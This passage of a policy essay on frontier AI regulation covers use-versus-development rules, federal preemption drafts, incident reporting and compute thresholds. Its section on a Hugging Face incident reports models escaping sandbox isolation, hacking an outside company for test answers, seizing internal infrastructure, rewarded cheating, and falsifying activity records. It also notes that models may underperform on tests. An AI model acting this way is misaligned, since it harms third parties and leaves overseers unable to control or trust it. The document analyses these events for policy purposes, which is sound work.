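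Narayanan and Kapoor stated their views on regulation more explicitly in 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* endorses regulators' emphasis on the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. It says it does not oppose training models to behave safely in general, since this can reduce harmful outputs and hinder casual attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor again place the primary defence against loss of control downstream. But they also treat deception by a model as an engineering problem for developers to address "during development and throughout deployment", a position O'Keefe could accept.

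The 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials to address biological risks, and cybersecurity help for schools, hospitals and power grids that can't defend themselves. They accept that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, but think it can gain only a few months before others match those models. They regard voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

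A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. But the paper argues that resilience has been neglected because the federal government is bad at coordinating many agencies and passing ordinary laws, which is also a reason to doubt that the necessary defences will be ready in time. That makes early warning from developers more useful, even if, as the paper holds, most of the defences belong elsewhere.

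The current state laws are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since the 2026 essay lists transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate can support. The laws let companies choose their safeguards, so a company's framework can rely on identity checks and account monitoring as well as the model's refusals. They regulate what a developer does, much of which happens outside the weights, even though people call them model laws.

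Powers to stop a release are harder to reconcile with their position. In the 2026 essay, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export controls on Fable 5 appear to meet all three criteria. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk would have met the first two but not the third, because the legislature had passed it in the ordinary way.

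A government can often wait to act on a hosted model, because the developer can still add a classifier or withdraw the product, as Anthropic did within weeks. A developer cannot rely on either measure after publishing a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most later defences against misuse of an open-weight model will have to come from networks, platforms and laboratories, so the developer's last effective opportunity to prevent that misuse is when it decides whether to publish the weights.

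## Where development ends and deployment begins

Many opponents of frontier AI laws would accept strict rules on what people do with AI if governments left model development alone. Their position depends on a clear line between development and deployment. A hammer is finished before anyone uses it, but a frontier model may already be in use, and causing harm, while its developer is still training it.

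### The argument for regulating use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a prominent advocate of this position. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the firm, argued that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how it is designed. Someone who hurts another person with a hammer can be taken to court, but no special law dictates how to make hammers. Lawmakers likewise held websites and their users responsible, and put no burdens on the protocols that carry web pages and email.

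Perault also has practical objections to rules on building models. Such rules protect the biggest firms from competition, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up can't. They also do little for victims, because a criminal who uses AI for fraud is equally guilty whatever paperwork the developer completed. Perault would rather train prosecutors, help agencies share information and enforce the laws that already forbid fraud and discrimination.

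The firm has a financial interest, since it invests in start-ups that could face these costs. Its argument still works for fraud, where the police can look for a culprit and a court can order compensation. But its historical examples leave out drugs and aircraft, whose manufacture governments regulate because a defect can kill many people before any court hears a case. Punishment after the event also does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack.

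a16z's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further than the firm's slogan. It begins with punishing harmful uses, but also suggests that a federal office test AI for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. Developers of the more powerful models would publish "AI model facts", similar to a nutrition label, stating who built the model, when, for what uses and in which languages. Congress would take the lead on development, while states would police harmful uses within their borders.

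A policy of testing whether models can evade human control applies to the models themselves, regardless of how anyone later uses them. The firm therefore accepts that the government should pay some attention to models before they cause harm. It still asks much less of developers than the state laws do, because the proposed label would not disclose whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the roadmap does not include published safety frameworks or compulsory incident reports.

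### Three reasons to act earlier

The fullest early case for rules on development came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so commercial interests were present on this side too. They identified three problems with leaving everything until a model is in use:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer predicting them, and can go unnoticed after training.
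- **Deployment safety.** Once a model is widely available, its developer can't reliably control what it does or prevent people from misusing it.
- **Proliferation.** A model can spread quickly, for example if someone steals or publishes its weights, and people can then avoid the original developer's safeguards.

A developer can look for dangerous abilities before release, but it has to guard the model's weights as soon as they exist and watch for misuse for as long as it sells access. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for development, deployment and the period afterwards. They proposed risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions that depend on the results, and reassessment when new information appears. They also considered requiring companies to get a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

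In 2023 this was largely a forecast, and the paper conceded that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. The forecast looks much more accurate for hacking now that GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over AISI's hardest test network. The bypass that led the government to restrict Fable 5 within days of its launch also shows the deployment problem clearly.

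The three problems support testing, security and monitoring, which protect the public from a model that will eventually be released or might be stolen. They don't justify every possible rule on development. Requiring a licence to train a model needs a further reason, such as evidence that training itself can cause harm, and there was little such evidence until 2026.

### The steps between training and sale

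Suppose a company finishes its main training run in March. In April its engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. In May the company lets a few outside firms try the model, and in June it sells access through its own servers. It publishes the weights in September, and in October a second company fine-tunes them for legal work and sells the result. April, May, June and September are all defensible dates for the model's deployment.

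The choice of date matters because control changes at each step. In April the model has no customers, but it may have wider access to the company's computers than any customer would give it. The developer can still withdraw the model in June, but not from September onwards. By October, the people who best understand the model's behaviour may work for the second company.

Fine-tuning can change a model greatly with little additional training. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers about Taiwan followed Beijing's official position. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and the new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed. Under a rule then proposed for SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned model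 unless the later training used more than 25 per cent of the original computation. Qwen 2's developer would therefore have been responsible for answers it had tried to prevent.

Even training is no longer just preparation. Developers train agents by giving them tasks on isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, where the agents run programs and edit files. If the isolation fails, a model in training can affect other people's systems. A law that treats all training as harmless therefore relies on the isolation working.

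### Howard's distinction between release and deployment

While California was debating SB 1047, AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a different division. He defines release as giving others the weights and code, and deployment as running a system that uses them. A company that publishes weights but runs no service has released a model without deploying it. OpenAI does the reverse with ChatGPT, selling access but keeping the weights.

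Howard would regulate only deployment. Weights are a list of numbers and do nothing until someone runs them, so on this view releasing them cannot directly cause harm. A developer also can't guarantee the safety of weights that anyone can alter within hours. A law that required this guarantee before release would end the publication of large open-weight models and leave companies like OpenAI, which rarely publish their weights, almost unaffected.

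The definitions are clearer than those in SB 1047, which used both words without defining them. The conclusion about open-weight models is less convincing. If a criminal gang downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, Howard's rule makes the gang the deployer, but the gang will not test the system for safety or arrange human oversight. Existing law would punish its crimes if the police caught it, but the rule gives nobody a duty to consider the danger beforehand.

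Howard's definition of deployment is also broader than most people's. It includes systems that a company runs only for itself, and Howard sees no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently. Connecting a model to outside systems during training counts too. Howard's proposal would therefore exempt an open-weight developer that only publishes a file but cover a closed developer's experiments long before any product went on sale.

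### The draft Great American AI Act

Much in the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 depended on where development ends. The FRONTIER Act has since succeeded the draft, but the draft remains the best example of how hard that boundary is to define.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as "the acts performed or directed by a developer" before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, and could have regulated activities "occurring upon or after the deployment"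 of a model, including the offering and use of products built on it.

The draft defined deployment in two ways. For the federal duties, a developer deployed a model by making it available to "a third party". The preemption section omitted the third party and referred only to making a model available for use, copying or combination with other software. A court could conclude that the drafters omitted the third party on purpose, so that a company deployed a model when its own engineers started using it. It could instead decide that making something available normally means offering it to someone else.

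Under the first reading, deployment in the earlier example begins in April, and a state could regulate the company's internal use and any safety testing from then on. Under the second reading, deployment begins no earlier than May, so a state law regulating those activities in April would be preempted. The table shows how the preemption section applies to each stage.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Harm that can begin there | Status under the preemption section |
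|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Theft of weights, agents escaping their sandbox | Development |
| Testing before release | The developer and invited testers | The same | Development, unless access for outsiders counts as deployment |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and agents | Loss of control, damage to company systems | Unclear |
| Access through the developer's servers | Customers | Misuse, accidents, misplaced reliance | Deployment |
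| Publication of weights | Anyone | Misuse with the safeguards removed | Deployment, but deciding beforehand whether the model is safe to publish is development |
| Fine-tuning by another company | That company | New behaviour that the first developer never tested | Development, with that company as the developer |

Oddly, under the row on published weights, states could have made rules about open-weight models after publication, when nobody can recall them, but could not have required a safety assessment before publication, when it might have changed the decision to publish. The draft did replace the state duties with federal ones. Large developers would have needed a framework covering internal use as well as deployment, and licensed outside organisations would have checked it.

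### Which state laws would fall

The sponsors' summary, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would leave state laws on AI use and deployment alone. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also concludes that it would largely preserve state authority over deployment and consumer applications. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, expects courts to strike down considerably more state law than these readings suggest.

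Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it has no settled meaning. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would preempt any state law with a connection to AI, and broader than "expressly regulates", which would preempt only laws that name development in their text. Bullock thinks courts would ask how a law works in practice and strike it down if its main function was to regulate development.

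Bullock relies partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law prevented states from imposing their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that its ban regulated sales, but the court held that it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

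On this reading, the draft would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly also have displaced these measures:

- Texas's AI law, which among other things forbids developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material
- California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data
- Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for its law on algorithmic bias
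- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions

Bullock worries most about laws that states have not written yet. Three years is a long time in AI, and state legislatures have so far found it much easier to act than Congress has. Bullock still calls the draft's federal safety duties the best anyone had proposed, and would support exchanging the three state frontier laws for them, but objects to also giving up a much larger and vaguely defined group of laws.

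The slaughterhouse case may be a weaker guide than Bullock suggests. As Bullock acknowledges, the federal meat law had broader preemption language, and the AI draft expressly protects state rules on offering a product. A court could apply that protection as written. Even the frontier laws might not be preempted entirely. California's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so publishing it is arguably an activity "upon" deployment, though the same statute's rules on assessing a model beforehand look like regulation of development.

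### A chatbot law that only training can satisfy

Several states have child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. Bullock is unsure whether the draft would have displaced them. These laws apply to operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, so at first they seem to regulate deployment.

A state law might forbid operators to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. An operator could comply by checking users' ages, scanning conversations for signs of distress and showing a crisis line number. None of this requires altering the model, and the state law would probably survive.

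Suppose these measures don't work well enough. Over a long conversation, the chatbot tends to agree with whatever a distressed child says, and the scanner misses this because no single message looks alarming. The only reliable remedy is to train the model to behave differently. Training and fine-tuning count as development under the draft, so the developer could argue that the law in effect regulates how models are built, just as California's ban on sales regulated slaughterhouses.

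The state would reply that it regulates what operators offer to children and that the draft expressly allows this. Operators could also comply without any model training by closing the service to children. The developer could answer that California's ban failed even though meat sellers had been free to stop selling pork, and a court could side with either.

The law's validity would then depend on the available technology. If someone invented a better scanner next year, operators could comply without retraining, and an invalid law might become valid with no change in its wording or in the harm to children. The draft would also treat an operator that fine-tunes its chatbot as a developer, but not a competitor that rents the same model unaltered.

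This is a poor way to divide responsibility between Congress and the states. The danger to the child arises in use, where a16z wants states to act, and its roadmap proposes protocols for chatbots whose users express suicidal thoughts. But the best remedy may be to change how the model is trained, where a16z wants Congress to lead. A rule that sorts laws by their technical remedy can stop states from addressing a harm that arises in use without making anyone else responsible for preventing it.

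### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had got around the isolation and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came five weeks later and attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale during the incident, played a smaller part. The models obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that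 no human had directed the dangerous actions.

The trouble had begun in training. On 12 May an agent that was supposed to work alone left a message for others, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how important it was. They fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the warnings came weeks before the breach.

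OpenAI found that attempts to cheat became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training had rewarded some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in the July test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

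The incident is strong evidence that AI can cause harm before its developer releases it. The damage was limited and nobody was hurt, but the victim was an outside company that had no say in OpenAI's experiment. The incident is also a clear example of unsafe behaviour that appeared during training and continued into testing.

A defender of regulating use could reply that running a test is a use of the model. Howard's definitions support this, because any running system that can affect the outside world counts as a deployment. But if use includes a developer's own experiments, a law on use has to place duties on developers before release. The principle of regulating use still holds, but it loses most of its practical appeal to companies that want fewer such duties.

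Existing criminal law does not easily fill the gap. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says a foreign state that did the same thing would likely have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Perault's hammer analogy assumes a person is using the tool, but here the intruder was software, and nobody at OpenAI had asked it to attack Hugging Face. LawAI sees a plausible case under the act but expects difficult arguments about intent and corporate responsibility.

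### Which reporting duties reached it

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's was in force. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the incident against the definition that all three share and finds that it arguably required no report. The harm was too small for most of the reportable categories. The remaining category was the rule on deceptive models, which has three conditions.

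The model must have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that some had falsified records of their own activity, according to Mission Local. This finding makes deception much easier to establish.

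Under California's law, the deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation tested hacking ability and was probably not meant to elicit deception of the developer.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. One could argue that an unplanned attack on a real company shows an increased risk, but a developer that wanted to stay silent would have had a credible legal excuse.

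The gap was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries for the state. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, since SB 1047 required reports of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured.

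The European Union's rules came closer, since they require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which regulates those models. But the legal definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems, and that "property" appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the break-in at Hugging Face does not meet the definition.

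The European Commission interprets the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers them. Neither the Commission's interpretation nor the Code binds the courts, but the Commission enforces the rules. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

Another obstacle was that the European duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never sold the research model. LawAI thinks the incident probably fell within the rules because GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, took part in the intrusion. A useful report then had to cover the research model too. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell the regulator about it.

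In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident. In another case, its agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so rules for internal use need to cover monitoring as well as reporting.

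The Great American AI Act would have handled reporting better than the state laws it would have displaced. It required a report within 15 days of a loss of control or a failure of a model's safeguards, even if no one was injured, and the report was to include whether the incident involved internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face incident but requires reports only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not require a report of that incident. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's text was already ten days old when it was introduced and predated the disclosure.

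### Internal deployment as a legal problem

California's law addresses internal use, but LawAI criticises the risk assessment summaries that large developers must send the state, because the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. A company that assesses its risks less carefully has less to disclose. Even after a reportable incident, a developer must tell the state little more than the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies.

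The internal model may also fall outside the law, since California's incident rules cover only models above the compute threshold. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is not publicly known whether the model passed the threshold. LawAI recommends that companies subject to the law report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. It also recommends requiring them to report the theft of unreleased weights immediately. Currently, if a foreign government stole such weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt.

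OpenAI now wants stronger rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. a16z had raised the same objection, and so had OpenAI when it told Newsom that young companies often can't absorb such costs.

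The objection has limited force while the heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, but it would matter more if California extended them to smaller firms. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and a rule can be useful to the public even if it also suits the company that proposes it.

### Risks that begin before release

Some harms arise only in deployment. A model can't reject a job applicant unfairly until an employer uses it to sort applications, and a false answer about medicine does no harm until a patient or doctor relies on it. An influence campaign has no effect until it reaches an audience. Regulators can usually learn more about these harms from the product and its users than from the training run.

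Misuse by outsiders also happens after they gain access to a model, but some of the best opportunities to prevent it come earlier, so the timing of the harm is a bad guide to when a rule should apply.

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as training has produced something worth stealing, even before launch. An unreleased model may be a better target than a public one, because it is often more capable and may have fewer safeguards. Rules on use would affect the thief only after the theft, if at all.

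Loss of control can also begin in training, testing or internal use. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and to run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. They think the gap between internal and public models may widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research. If so, a law that takes effect when a product goes on sale will not cover the period when outsiders know least about the most capable models.

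## Whether computing power, cost and company size track risk

A law that imposes duties before a model's release must establish who has to comply before anyone knows what the model can do. Lawmakers therefore need a trigger, a fact that is available early and determines who must comply. Similarly, a road safety rule might require lorries above a certain weight to stop for inspection. Weight does not show whether a vehicle's brakes work, but heavy lorries do more damage when their brakes fail, and inspectors can weigh a lorry without examining its brakes.

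### The triggers in the laws

SB 1047 would have covered a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have been covered if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The three state laws kept the 10²⁶ figure, dropped the cost test and used revenue to decide which companies had the heavier duties.

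The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but only presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its abilities and number of users. The American laws have no procedure for exempting a model above their thresholds or adding one below them.

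| Law or bill | Training computation | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Computation costing over $100 million |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue over $50 million for any duty, over $500 million for the heavier ones |
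| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | More than 10²⁶ | None for the basic duties; revenue and AI spending for the two higher tiers |

### The FRONTIER Act and its tiers

Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act draft. The sponsors left out the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and rewrote the conditions that trigger the law's requirements. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

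The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also owes the duties of those below it:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A **large frontier developer** has also, over the previous 36 months, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
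- A **very large frontier developer** has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an assessor, licensed by the government, that reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. In the statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

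The new tiers respond to a weakness in the draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, which the state laws do not. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products could have trained the most powerful model in the world without having any obligations under the draft. The Canary Institute's commentary calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an earlier post in the same series, observed that the draft treated almost every developer as either "large" or not covered at all.

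According to the commentary, the FRONTIER Act fixes the loophole, but it does so only partly. The two higher tiers require both the spending and the revenue, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a framework, an audit or registration. If it never deployed a model, it would not need a transparency report either, and would only have to report incidents. Such a company could be running a very capable model internally, and the Hugging Face incident began with a model in internal use. Requiring either the spending or the revenue would close the gap, but it would also put a company with large sales and little AI spending into a higher tier.

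A smaller flaw in the spending test is that it counts money spent on securing and evaluating AI as well as on building it, so a company just under $1 billion could move into a more heavily regulated tier by hiring more safety testers. Few companies will be that close to the threshold, and an audit's cost is small compared with $1 billion, so the flaw probably won't discourage much testing.

### Why lawmakers count operations

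Before training starts, a developer can calculate how much computation it will use, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether the model will be able to design a pathogen. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40 per cent of that speed, together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An outsider could check the total against a cloud provider's bills.

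The threshold spares small firms because the run is so expensive. It takes about 69 million chip-hours, which comes to $139 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model won't cross the threshold inadvertently.

Cost on its own is a worse trigger, because prices change. If the rental price in this example fell from $2 to $1.40, the run would cost $97 million and SB 1047 would no longer have covered the model, even though its computation and abilities would be the same. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect on a threshold set in operations, which would cover more companies each year as more could afford to cross it. Some of those companies will be training models far behind the leading ones by then.

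Defenders of compute thresholds don't generally present them as measures of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using computation as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The American laws follow this advice in part. They use the threshold to identify developers, and a large developer's framework must then explain how it tests models for dangerous capabilities. But a model that passes every test still counts as a frontier model, and a dangerous model below the threshold never enters the process. The European rules fit Heim and Koessler's idea better, because the Commission can exclude models the filter wrongly catches and add those it misses.

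### Small models and long runs

Biology offers the best support for Newsom's complaint that a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, one hundredth of the American threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this problem by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

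Lowering the computing threshold in the present laws would probably not cover specialized biological tools. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks, and the state definitions are similar. A program that only designs proteins is unlikely to qualify, however much computation it used. The biological tools without safeguards that Bengio and colleagues describe therefore fall outside these laws both because they use too little computation and because they are too specialized. To cover them, lawmakers would need a trigger based on a tool's subject area.

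Another objection is that the laws count the computation used to train a model but not the computation used to run it. A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, tries several approaches or works as a team of agents. Two customers can therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much they spend.

Adding this computation to the total wouldn't help much. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. With 100 billion active parameters, an agent that works through 100 million tokens uses 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-millionth of the threshold. That may be enough to break into a network, but it would barely change a training total. Adding up every customer's use would give a much larger number, but one that mostly reflected the model's popularity. The better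 remedy is to test the model with as much time and money as a serious attacker would use. AISI did something like this in its Zero Energy runs by letting models work for many hours.

The laws' computing totals already include part of the shift towards reasoning. Companies teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count the computation used for reinforcement learning. The EU act's recitals also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which matters when a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one.

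### When a capability slips below the threshold

Training methods improve, so developers can reach the same level of performance with less computation each year, and a fixed computation threshold could quickly go out of date. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

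Suppose a model first gains a dangerous ability, such as planning an attack on a power grid, after 3 × 10²⁶ operations of training. Suppose also that the computation needed for that ability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a new model needs

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations.

After one year, training a model with the ability takes exactly 10²⁶ operations. The American laws cover only models above that figure, so from then on a developer can train a new one without any duties under those laws. The number of operations needed falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after two years and reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 3.1 years.

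A published estimate gives nearly the same answer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The requirement has to fall by a factor of three, or 1.585 halvings, so it could drop below 10²⁶ for a new model after about 12.7 months. The study's range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which gives eight to 22 months for the full drop. The study measured how well models predict text, and skill in hacking or biology may not improve at the same rate. The data also end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the true halving time could now be well outside that range.

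The price of using AI also depends on the cost of chips, competition between sellers and how efficiently a company runs its servers, so it can fall sharply while the computation needed for training stays the same. The laws set their thresholds in training operations, so it would be a mistake to put price changes into the formula. If prices fell tenfold in a year, the formula would make the capability appear to drop below the threshold in less than six months.

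A fixed threshold works reasonably well for early warning, because it covers the first model with the ability and gives defenders about a year before an uncovered developer can match it. The leading companies' later models also stay covered as long as they keep using more computation. But after about a year, the threshold no longer keeps the ability out of the wrong hands, because the uncovered developer can publish its model's weights without a safety assessment.

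Some of the leading companies' models can also fall outside the rules. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to cover each of its frontier models, but a compact model below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model. The company could release a compact model with the same dangerous ability as last year's flagship, and the Act would not require the framework to cover it.

The Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, and must review the figure at least every two years. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years. Even if the Under Secretary found that models of 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous, the Act would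 not allow a lower threshold to cover them. The power to raise the threshold makes sense because it protects companies that fall behind the frontier as chips get cheaper. The Canary Institute wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the figure rather than raise it. It would be better still to allow both, perhaps with a vote in Congress before any reduction brought in new companies.

### Testing, use and the company itself

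Testing what a model can do indicates how dangerous it is much better than counting computing operations does. But if test results determine which developers the law covers, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A developer that wants to avoid coverage also has a reason to test half-heartedly, and the model itself may underperform. Capability tests are therefore better for deciding which safeguards a covered model needs than for deciding which developers the law covers.

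A trigger based on use applies when a deployer uses a model for something sensitive, such as sorting job applicants or advising patients. Lawmakers can write it without knowing how the model was built, and it does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But it does not cover a criminal working alone or a developer's experiments on its own computers. For misinformation, audience size is a better trigger than the type of use, because a false story with ten readers does little damage whichever model wrote it.

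*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. Much of what makes a developer safe or dangerous, such as its security, its treatment of staff who raise concerns and its internal use of AI, affects everything it builds. A legal trigger based on a model's characteristics can also become obsolete when developers find a new training method, whereas the company is likely to stay near the frontier through several such changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that one possible trigger is how much a company spends on AI research and development.

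This approach would have suited the Hugging Face incident because it would have put OpenAI's monitoring and the isolation of its tests under supervision, whether or not the research model had passed 10²⁶ operations. It would also cover the compact flagship in the earlier example.

The FRONTIER Act bases its higher tiers on spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, but a company's spending counts only if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and most of the duties still concern frontier models. The Act also ties the government's best source of warnings to company size. An outside assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Only very large developers have to retain an assessor, so the government would depend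 mainly on self-reporting from everyone else.

Entity-based rules are weakest against small developers. Five people with a modest budget could train a specialised biological tool, or fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and stay far below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore works well only for risks that require a large organisation.

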